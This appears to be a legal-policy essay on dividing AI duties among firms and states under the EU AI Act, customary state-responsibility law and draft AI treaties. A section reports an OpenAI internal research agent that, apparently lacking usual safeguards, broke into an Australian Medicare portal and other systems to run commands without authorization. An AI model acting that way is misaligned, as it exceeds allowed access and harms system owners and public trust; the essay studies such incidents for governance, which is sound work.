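The treaties on arms, waste and aircraft divide duties between governments and were not written with AI in mind. The European Union's AI Act covers AI directly, but it binds firms and public bodies instead of states. It divides AI duties by role in more detail than any other law. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on August 1, 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026, before many of its duties had begun to apply.

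### The roles

The Act distinguishes a model from a system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. One company often makes the model and another makes the system, and each has its own duties.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines roles by what an organization does with AI, so a small firm can have the same role as a large one. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. The table lists the main duties for "high-risk" systems, the category with the most rules.

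| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Manage risks, document the design, complete a conformity assessment, attach the CE mark, correct faults |
| Importer | An EU firm that brings in a system under a foreign firm's name | Check that the provider has done the assessment and paperwork; hold the system back if there is reason to doubt them |
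| Distributor | Any other firm in the supply chain that makes the system available | Check the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions |
| Deployer | An organization that uses the system professionally | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee it, monitor it, keep logs, report incidents |

In a conformity assessment, the provider, or sometimes an outside body, checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider then uses the CE mark to declare that it does.

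A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, or a safety component of one. Many medical devices qualify. It is usually also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. Most systems fall into neither group. While preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that 85 percent of systems would face no requirements.

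Deployers mainly have to monitor a system once it is in use. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If using the system as instructed could create a risk, the deployer must stop using it. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms to assess the effect on people's rights before they use most systems on the Act's high-risk list.

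### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and give other documentation to firms that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

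Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's cutoff. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties but not from these additional duties.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, model providers should estimate their total training compute before the main training run begins, since they plan it in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but they bear the burden of proof and can't cite their safeguards as evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below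 the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Act defines the capabilities that put a model in this group by comparison with "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects the required level to rise over time. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a dangerous capability that once took 10^26 operations drops below the compute threshold within two years. A new model with that capability would probably no longer be among the most advanced either. Unless the Commission designated it because of its impact, the extra duties might not apply to it, even though the capability would be as dangerous as before.

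### Reach abroad

The Act applies to foreign companies that put systems or models on the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use a system's output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. If a clinic in Poland sends scans to a radiology firm in India that reads them with AI, the Act covers the Indian firm.

Freshfields, a law firm, points out that the importer and distributor roles apply only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. This means nobody in the EU has an importer's duty to check a foreign general-purpose model. Instead, the foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU, although many open-weight providers are exempt. The Act also excludes AI that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes, and a treaty between states could hardly ignore those uses.

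### What applies now

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved several dates.

| Duty | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Added bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, from December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose model duties | August 2, 2025; two years later for models already on the market | No delay |
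| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Gave existing systems until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output |
| High-risk systems on the sensitive-use list | December 2, 2027 | Delayed from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Delayed from August 2, 2027 |

Deployers have few duties under the Act today. They must obey the bans, support their staff's understanding of AI, and, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* notes, tell people about deepfakes and some other uses. Most of the current burden is on model providers. Schwab and colleagues found the reverse pattern in their twenty jurisdictions.

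The EU delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up supervisory authorities. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). An AI treaty could face the same problem on a larger scale, because a few developers can start quickly under a common code, while rules for thousands of hospitals and employers need inspectors in every country.

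### A hospital that changes its diagnostic system

A hospital in Kraków buys a system that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. A Dutch vendor built the system on a Californian developer's general-purpose model. This example is set in 2029, and the system is new to the market, so that all the duties apply. The Californian company is the provider of the model, the Dutch company is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. There is no importer because the vendor is in the EU.

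The hospital finds that the system misses too many cases among its older patients. It fine-tunes the system by training it a little further on the hospital's own scans. This could make the hospital a provider of the system, a provider of the model, both or neither.

For the system, the answer is in the European Commission's *Article 25*. A deployer becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The result depends on what the hospital does:

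- If the vendor planned for local fine-tuning and included it in the assessment, the hospital remains a deployer.
- If the vendor didn't plan for it and the change affects compliance, for instance because the system now raises more false alarms, the hospital becomes the provider.
- If the hospital adapts the system to look for lung cancer, it becomes the provider, because the assessment covered only tuberculosis.
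- If it puts its own name on the system, it becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else, although a contract can leave the duties with the vendor.

A deployer can become a provider without retraining a system. A hospital that set up an ordinary chatbot to diagnose patients could become one, because it would have given a low-risk system a high-risk purpose.

As the new provider, the Kraków hospital would need its own conformity assessment, technical documentation and CE mark. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system but would have to help the hospital. Since the 2026 amendments, that help explicitly includes adequate documentation, a warning about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. A vendor can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception covers the chatbot company but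 probably not the Dutch vendor, whose system was high-risk from the start.

The test for the model is different. According to the Commission's FAQ, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the Californian model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. Eight H100 chips would do about 2 × 10^21 operations in a week, so the hospital would have to run them continuously for about a century to become a provider of the model.

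The vendor would also fall far short if it adapted the model with 1,000 of these chips for a month, which would supply about a tenth of the required computation. But if it started from a small open model trained with 10^23 operations, the same chips would pass the one-third threshold in just under a day. The vendor would then have a model provider's duties, but only for its modification. It would have to document the changes and the new training data, while the original developer would remain responsible for the original model.

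So the hospital could easily become the provider of the system but is very unlikely to become the provider of the model. The details may change, because the Commission must decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit for products such as medical devices, where other EU safety law gives equivalent protection.

### Disputes over roles and missing information

Lawyers disagreed from the beginning about when fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer set out two readings of the 2024 text in *Global AI Governance*. Under the first, even slight fine-tuning makes the firm a provider, but its duties are limited to the change. Under the second, which they prefer, a firm becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's risks, for example by removing safety features or training on biased data.

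The Commission's one-third rule is easier to apply than either reading, but it measures effort instead of danger, since someone can remove a model's refusals with very little computation. Hacker and colleagues made the same objection to a failed Californian bill that would have treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. The rule is also most lenient for the largest models, because a third of a larger total is more computation.

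Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the one-third figure as an "indicative criterion". According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission will decide case by case whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still treat a firm that removes safeguards as a provider, but the FAQ mentions only computation, so such a firm would have little reason to expect that.

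The boundary is less settled for AI systems. The definition of substantial modification does not make clear whether the hospital's change would count if it only made the diagnoses more accurate. In June 2026 the AI Office was still writing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE.

The rules also leave gaps in the information that firms receive:

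- A model provider owes documentation to companies that build systems on the model, but not to deployers. The hospital has to rely on whatever the vendor puts in the instructions.
- The amount of training computation goes in the file for the AI Office. It is not among the items that the FAQ lists for firms building on the model, although those firms need it to apply the one-third rule.
- Providers of open-weight models without systemic risk can be exempt from giving these firms any documentation.
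- The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, even if the model is open. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download will rarely know whom to make an agreement with.
- Suppliers can invoke trade secrets when a new provider asks for help.

The EU partly responded in 2026 by specifying what the first provider must hand over and adding fines for refusing. The fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers evidently thought the general wording of 2024 was too weak, though no court had tested it because the duty had not yet applied to anyone.

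The Act has seen very little enforcement. No authority can yet punish a hospital or vendor for breaching the high-risk rules. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. In the year before that, it promised to treat companies that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith. Four months is too short to show whether the threat of fines changes what developers do. The Act is therefore useful mainly as a detailed set of rules, and there is almost no evidence yet that those rules make AI safer.

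### From firms to states

Hacker and colleagues apply the distinction between developers and deployers to countries. They count perhaps two to four genuine "developer states" and classify most others as deployers. In their view, countries whose firms significantly modify models do not fit clearly into either group.

The Act's best idea for a treaty is to give each duty to whoever has the control and information to carry it out. For example, a provider breaks the new ban on sexual deepfakes by selling a system that predictably makes such images without reasonable safeguards, while a deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A company that runs its own service may be expected to track misuse, but the recitals acknowledge that a company that has released open weights can do less. The same reasoning supports making the AI-developing state responsible for safeguards and the AI-deploying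 state responsible for policing misuse.

The Act's rule for when another party becomes the provider would also be useful in a treaty. It applies automatically, like the ozone treaty's production limits, but it also requires the previous provider to share what it knows.

But the Act works inside a union with common institutions. The Commission supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU, national authorities supervise most of the systems built on them, and the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A treaty would have to create an international body to do these jobs or rely on governments to police each other. Even the AI Office's new inspection powers, which cover certain AI systems, let its staff enter only premises in the EU, so they would need American cooperation to inspect the developer's office in California.

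The EU's main leverage is access to its market. A foreign developer that ignores the Act could lose its customers in 27 countries. Hacker and colleagues warn that small states lack this power, because they usually cannot reach a foreign company's people or assets. If Malawi banned a model, the lost sales would hardly affect the developer, but losing the model might badly hurt Malawian hospitals. This supports a treaty, which could require the developer's own government to enforce the rules that Malawi cannot. Loss of market access would also be a poor sanction for breaking training limits, because a government can train a military model that it never intends to sell.

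A firm usually has one role in a given transaction, but a state can hold several through its different firms, so a treaty should attach duties to each activity. It should not copy the rule that releases the first provider of a system. Under that rule, if a firm in state C retrained a model from state A, A would lose responsibility for a model its own company built. The Commission's approach to modified models is safer because the original provider keeps its duties and the modifier takes on new ones.

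### A rule for states that modify imported models

The following rule is an inference from the Act and the Commission's guidance, neither of which assigns roles to states:

1. A state whose firms modify an imported model takes on an AI-developing state's duties for the new version if the modifications together use more than a third of the original training computation.
2. It takes on the same duties, however little computation its firms used, if a modification adds a capability that the treaty restricts or removes a safeguard that the treaty requires.
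3. These duties cover the modification and its effects. The original developer's state keeps its duties for the original model and must share test results and known faults.
4. In all other cases, the state remains an AI-deploying state with respect to that model.

Under this rule, a hospital that fine-tunes a model would not change its country's role, and neither would most national programs that adapt a foreign model to a local language. If a company modified a powerful open-weight model so that it no longer refused harmful requests, and then published the result, the company's home state would have to act even if the work took only an afternoon.

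The first clause counts modifications together so that a firm cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one large project into several small ones. Any limit on total training computation would need a separate count that includes the original run. With a limit of 10^26 operations, for example, a firm could import a model trained with 9 × 10^25 and exceed the limit by adding 2 × 10^25, which is only 22 percent of the original amount.

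The second clause would be the hardest to apply, because nobody knows whether a modification has made a model more dangerous until someone tests it. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own preferred reading of the Act, which would require every firm that fine-tunes a model to check that it had not increased the risks, and they worry about the cost for smaller companies. A treaty could limit the burden by requiring tests only when the original model already has dangerous capabilities or depends on safeguards to contain them. The clause would still miss people who work anonymously, as aviation's rule on modifications does.

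## When a state answers for AI misuse across borders

Even without an AI treaty, governments owe each other duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. If someone used a foreign AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital's government could rely on those duties today.

Much of this law appears in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's members, who are legal experts. International courts often cite the articles, although they are not a treaty, and lawyers generally accept most of them as an accurate account of customary international law. Lawyers use them to decide whether a state has broken a rule from another source, and what it owes if it has. The articles contain no rules about pollution,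 hacking or AI.

### Breach and attribution

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the harder condition to meet for AI. Companies train most models, criminals commit most misuse, and a state does not answer for private conduct just because it happened on its territory. The main routes to attribution are these:

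- Article 4: a state answers for its own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. Under Article 7 it does so even when they exceed their orders.
- Article 8: a state answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11: a state answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The International Court of Justice applies Article 8's test strictly. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. In 1986 the Court refused to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own actions, including arming the rebels. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test for organized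 armed groups, but the Court declined to follow it in 2007.

Article 11 reflects the Court's reasoning in the Tehran hostages case. When militants seized the US embassy in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. After Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept the hostages, the militants' acts became acts of the Iranian state.

These rules would make it hard to prove a claim against China over the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic detected. A victim would have to show that the hackers were officials, or that officials had instructed them or controlled the operation. Showing that officials had funded or encouraged the hackers would not be enough.

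The rules are stricter for a government that trains or runs its own models. If a ministry's agent broke into a foreign network, the ministry could hardly escape responsibility by arguing that the agent had disobeyed, since Article 7 makes a state responsible for officials who disobey instructions. The Commission was writing about people, so applying the article to software is an inference, but it seems a safe one. A state that moves AI development from companies into a public agency therefore takes on more legal risk.

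### Aid or assistance

Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The Court has accepted this rule as customary law. Lawyers still argue about whether knowledge is enough or the helper must also want the act to happen.

Article 16 will rarely apply to AI as companies sell it now. It covers help to another state, so a supplier state cannot breach it by helping an ordinary criminal gang. The help must also come from the state itself, and when a company sells a subscription to a foreign customer, the sale is not an act of the company's government.

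An export licence is an act of government. When the US Department of Commerce required licences for Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026, it put its own officials in charge of deciding who could have them. If those officials licensed a model for a foreign spy agency knowing that the agency would use it to shut down hospitals, the United States could be responsible for assisting the attacks. A supplier state that tightens its export controls can therefore become easier to hold responsible for its exports. Article 16 still requires knowledge of a particular wrongful act, which is a stricter test than the risk of misuse that an arms exporter has to assess.

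### Due diligence

Victims have a better chance with a claim based on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states. A victim doesn't have to attribute the private act to the state, because the state's own failure to take those steps is the breach. Courts have developed this duty in disputes that didn't involve computers.

Accounts of state responsibility for cross-border harm usually begin with the Trail Smelter arbitration. Fumes from a company's smelter in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The tribunal had already awarded the United States $78,000 when, in 1941, it set limits on the smelter's emissions. It held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, when the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing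 evidence" of the injury. Canada had agreed to the arbitration in advance, and the fumes came from one known smelter, so the tribunal had an easier task than a court would have with a cyberattack.

In the *Corfu Channel* case, the Court held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the minelaying, and it had not warned the ships. Control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but the victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because it cannot investigate in that territory.

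In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina objected to mills that Uruguay had authorized on their shared river. The Court explained in 2010 that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them against private operators as well as public ones. If an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must have the effects assessed first. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by failing to inform the joint river commission before authorizing the mills, but Argentina could not prove that the one completed mill had caused the pollution it alleged.

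The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 treated due diligence as a duty to make a proper effort, without having to guarantee success, and held that the effort required depends partly on a state's capabilities. A state with few resources has to do less, but it cannot claim a general exemption because it is poor. The Court also confirmed that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. Although the opinion is advisory and concerns the environment, it supports the idea that Estonia and Malawi could have the same duty to police AI misuse while Estonia has to do much more to fulfil it.

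Governments disagree about how much of this applies online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, but called this a voluntary norm. France, the Netherlands and Japan treat due diligence in cyberspace as law. Britain and Israel have said that states' practice does not yet establish such a rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its legal experts accepted the duty when an operation has serious consequences for another state, but did not think a state must monitor its networks to find such operations.

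### Why the rules on hazardous activities fit badly

In 2001 the Commission also adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. At first sight, they seem to contain what an AI treaty would need. A state must authorize a hazardous activity before it starts, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed. In an emergency it must warn them without delay. The definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers describe the danger from frontier models.

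But Article 1 limits the prevention articles to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission had in mind harm that physically crosses a border, such as poisoned rivers, explosions and radioactive fallout. The articles could therefore cover a data center that released hot water into a shared river, but probably not a cyberattack run from that data center.

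A direct attack on a hospital's computers might count as physical harm, since computers are physical and the attack can stop ventilators. That argument is much weaker for a model that gives a stranger instructions for making a pathogen, because the physical harm then results from another person's choice and happens wherever that person is. It is also harder to know which states to notify than it is when planning a dam, where the downstream neighbors are known, because the victims of an AI model could be anywhere.

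The prevention articles have never become a treaty either. Some of their rules bind states as customary law, including the duty to assess industrial projects that the Court recognized in *Pulp Mills*. No court has extended that duty to training or releasing a model.

### Criminals who use a foreign service

Suppose a criminal gang in state C, with no government connections, attacks the hospital in state D using the service that state A's company runs in state B.

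Legally, none of the other states has committed the attack. C has the clearest duty, because the gang is within reach of its police. Once C knows about the gang, or the evidence is so strong that it must know, it has to take reasonable steps to stop it. If C belongs to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, it must also make hacking a crime and help D investigate. If C has only three trained investigators for the whole country, the duty to take reasonable steps may require little of it, and D could have no claim even though the gang remains free.

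A's position depends on what its government knew. The company may have noticed the gang's requests, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. The same is true of B and the data center's owner. D should therefore notify all three governments in writing, with the evidence, as soon as it can. After that, A could hardly claim ignorance if it let the company keep serving the gang. A's lawyers might still deny that due diligence binds states in cyberspace.

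The threshold of serious harm is another obstacle. An attack that shuts down an emergency ward would probably meet it. A thousand small frauds against pensioners in D might do more damage in total, but each would look like ordinary crime, and it is unclear whether a court would consider their combined harm.

### Criminals who run open weights in a third country

Suppose next that the company in A has published its weights, and the gang in C runs a copy on chips rented in B.

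By the time of the attack, A's government can no longer make the company cut anyone off, so D would have to argue that A was careless months earlier, when it let the company publish the model. The law is least developed on this question. D could cite *Pulp Mills* to argue that a vigilant state would have had the model assessed before release. A would reply that publishing software is lawful, that thousands of people use the model harmlessly, and that nobody could have foreseen this attack on this hospital. A would probably win, unless its own testers had warned it that the model could carry out exactly this kind of attack.

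B's position is closer to Albania's, since the harmful activity is happening on B's territory. If D tells B which data center is involved and B does nothing, B is knowingly allowing the attack to continue. Before D's warning, B's responsibility is doubtful. Albania was watching its channel, but most governments do not watch what customers run in private data centers, and the majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is that they do not have to. This creates a perverse incentive, because a government that avoids looking is better protected than one that keeps a register of customers. A court might still refuse to excuse deliberate blindness.

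The United States is not responsible for what happens in the data center just because an American company owns it. D could ask the US government to order the owner to act, but no settled rule obliges it to do so. The gang could also move its copy of the model to another country within hours, and D would have to start again with a new government. D's evidence depends on investigators tracing the attack to a particular site.

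### The agent that broke into an Australian portal

Sometimes a developer's own agent causes the damage and there is no criminal to pursue. This happened to Australia in June 2026. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) described it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November show how it happened. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way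 to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that the agent got into three other systems.

The news took three months to reach the people responsible for national cyber security:

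| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI e-mails an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff see the e-mail in a daily check | 84 |
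| September 19 | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after it knew. If New York's 72-hour reporting rule had applied from August 12, it would have required a report by August 15, but to New York rather than the Australian government. Australian agencies took another nine days to pass the message on, so a duty on developers would have removed only part of the delay.

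Australia would have a weak claim against the United States under the law of state responsibility. OpenAI is a private company, nothing suggests that American officials instructed or controlled the agent, and the United States has not adopted its conduct. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes a model hacking a government of its own volition. The lack of human intent would not matter much, because Article 2 does not require intent and careless supervision could breach a duty of due diligence. But that breach would be hard to show, because OpenAI itself had apparently not noticed the hack for weeks, so the US government could hardly have known in time to stop it. Serious harm would also be hard to show, because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

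A second case would be different because the United States now knows that agents in training can break into foreign systems. If such an agent stopped a hospital's ventilators next year, the victim could argue that a vigilant government would by then have required developers to contain their agents. The argument would be strong, though no court has yet accepted it.

Australia turned to the company and to its own laws. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and its handling of the response, and promised money for cyber defense and a local response task force. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government ordered its departments to check their outdated computer systems. The government also commissioned a rapid review to consider whether existing offences and penalties were adequate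 and what AI firms should have to report, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C).

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and set up an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalize companies that do not report incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This is close to a state's duty of due diligence, but applied to a company. The offence is only an option so far, and Bot Mutiny relays a report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties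 over the June breach.

Domestic law is unsettled elsewhere too. American prosecutors have long experience with human hackers, but ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) suggests they have no obvious defendant when an AI agent acts alone. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the main gaps in liability for agents concern model developers.

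Australia, a rich customer and an American ally, got an apology and some money without any international claim. A poorer country with the same complaint might have received only the e-mail.

### Whether states must already regulate dangerous AI

Some scholars think that existing law goes much further. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The argument has four steps:

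1. Experts do not agree on the probability of extinction, but it is not zero, and the harm would be irreversible.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain.
3. The principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds states that never signed a treaty about AI.
4. The right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Read together with the precautionary principle, it obliges states to regulate AI development.

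Druzin and colleagues regard this as a way around the lack of a treaty, since neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention deals directly with extinction. If they are right, states that develop AI would bear the heaviest burden, because only they have power over the developers. The result would be much like a role-based treaty, but states would not have to negotiate it.

The third step is the most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. The International Court of Justice has used precaution as a guide to interpreting treaties and to judging what due diligence requires, but it has not declared a free-standing rule that obliges states to regulate every technology that might be catastrophic. Precaution can also favor developers if delaying a model delays life-saving treatments.

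The right to life is a firmer basis, at least in Europe. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated this right after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier, and they had not acted on it. Governments have had many warnings about AI, some from their own ministers. But China and the United States, where most frontier models are trained, are not subject to that court. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has ratified it but denies that it protects people outside American territory.

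Even a court that accepted the duty would face problems of foreseeability, causation and proof:

- **Foreseeability.** The Istanbul report identified the site and the gas. Warnings about AI are mostly general, and researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. A state would have more trouble pleading surprise over hacking, where testers have measured what the models can do.
- **Causation.** To get compensation, a victim must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the state's failure and the harm. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded Bosnia no compensation for this, because nobody could show that Serbia's efforts would have succeeded. A developing state could likewise argue that criminals would have used another country's model.
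- **Proof.** The evidence about a training run is inside a company in another country. *Corfu Channel* allows inferences, but a court would still need some facts to infer from.

Timing is another difficulty, because under Article 14 of the 2001 articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If the event were human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim. A duty to assess a risk is more useful, because a state breaches it by failing to make the assessment, whether or not any harm follows. The most defensible version of the argument is therefore that a state which knows its companies are training dangerous models must at least have the risk assessed and supervise those companies. This would not require a FLOP threshold or a ban, since due diligence leaves the choice of measures largely to each state.

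### The gaps a treaty would have to fill

| Role | Settled in general international law | Disputed, or only proposed by scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier state, including an AI-developing state | It must not knowingly help another state to commit a wrongful act | Testing models before release, containing agents in training, warning foreign governments |
| Host state | It must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against other states' rights | How the rule applies to computing, and whether the state must look for misuse |
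| AI-deploying state | The same rule, applied to its residents' acts | How much policing is enough for a state with few resources |

For supplier states, a treaty would have to specify what due diligence requires before any particular harm is apparent. That includes assessing models before release, containing agents during training, and warning foreign governments within a fixed number of hours. The deadline should run from when the company discovers an incident, so that a government cannot gain time by remaining uninformed. Each government would also need a staffed contact point so that warnings do not go to a public inbox.

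A treaty could also make states answer for private companies, as space law does. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space, and a 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule would be reasonable for damage that a developer's own AI agents do during training and testing, because the developer chose to run them. It would be too harsh for misuse by strangers, which a supplier can reduce but not fully prevent.

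The treaty should require host states to register large data centers and make operators identify their customers and keep records, so that a government could no longer avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant. It should also set a deadline for stopping an attack after a credible warning.

States that deploy AI already have the clearest duty, but what it requires of each state depends on that state's resources. A treaty could set a minimum for all of them, such as having criminal laws, preserving evidence and naming an investigator, and fund it for states that can't afford it. Without that funding, the flexible standard leaves victims of crimes committed from poor states with no remedy.

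The treaty would also need a body to decide disputes. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. If neither country would accept a court's jurisdiction in an AI treaty, a standing panel with access to companies' records could at least establish what happened. Australia had to learn this from the company responsible.

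## What draft AI agreements ask of states that do not train frontier models

Researchers have drafted treaties that would fill some of the gaps in international law. Most of the drafts address the danger of frontier training, so they focus on the United States and China. Other states matter mainly because someone might hide chips or secretly train a model there, but they would still have substantial duties under the drafts.

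The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

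### How far down the training limits reach

The MIRI draft requires every member to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and to report runs above 10^22 before they start. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10^24 limit, so the ban would cover models well short of the frontier, probably including those of the French and Canadian developers that fall below California's threshold.

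Other drafts set very different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, starts from the threshold of 10^26 operations that several governments had adopted. The last column of the table below assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

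| Draft | Threshold | What happens above it | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | International regulation | 1 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 10 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 100 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | The developer needs a licence | 1,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | 1,000 |
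| PauseAI | 10^25 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 10,000 |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban | 25,000 |
| Belfield | 10^26 | Extra government scrutiny | 100,000 |

Any country with a single advanced chip could become an AI-developing state under the lowest threshold, while only a few countries could under the highest. The choice of threshold affects which states have a developer's duties more than any definition of the role does.

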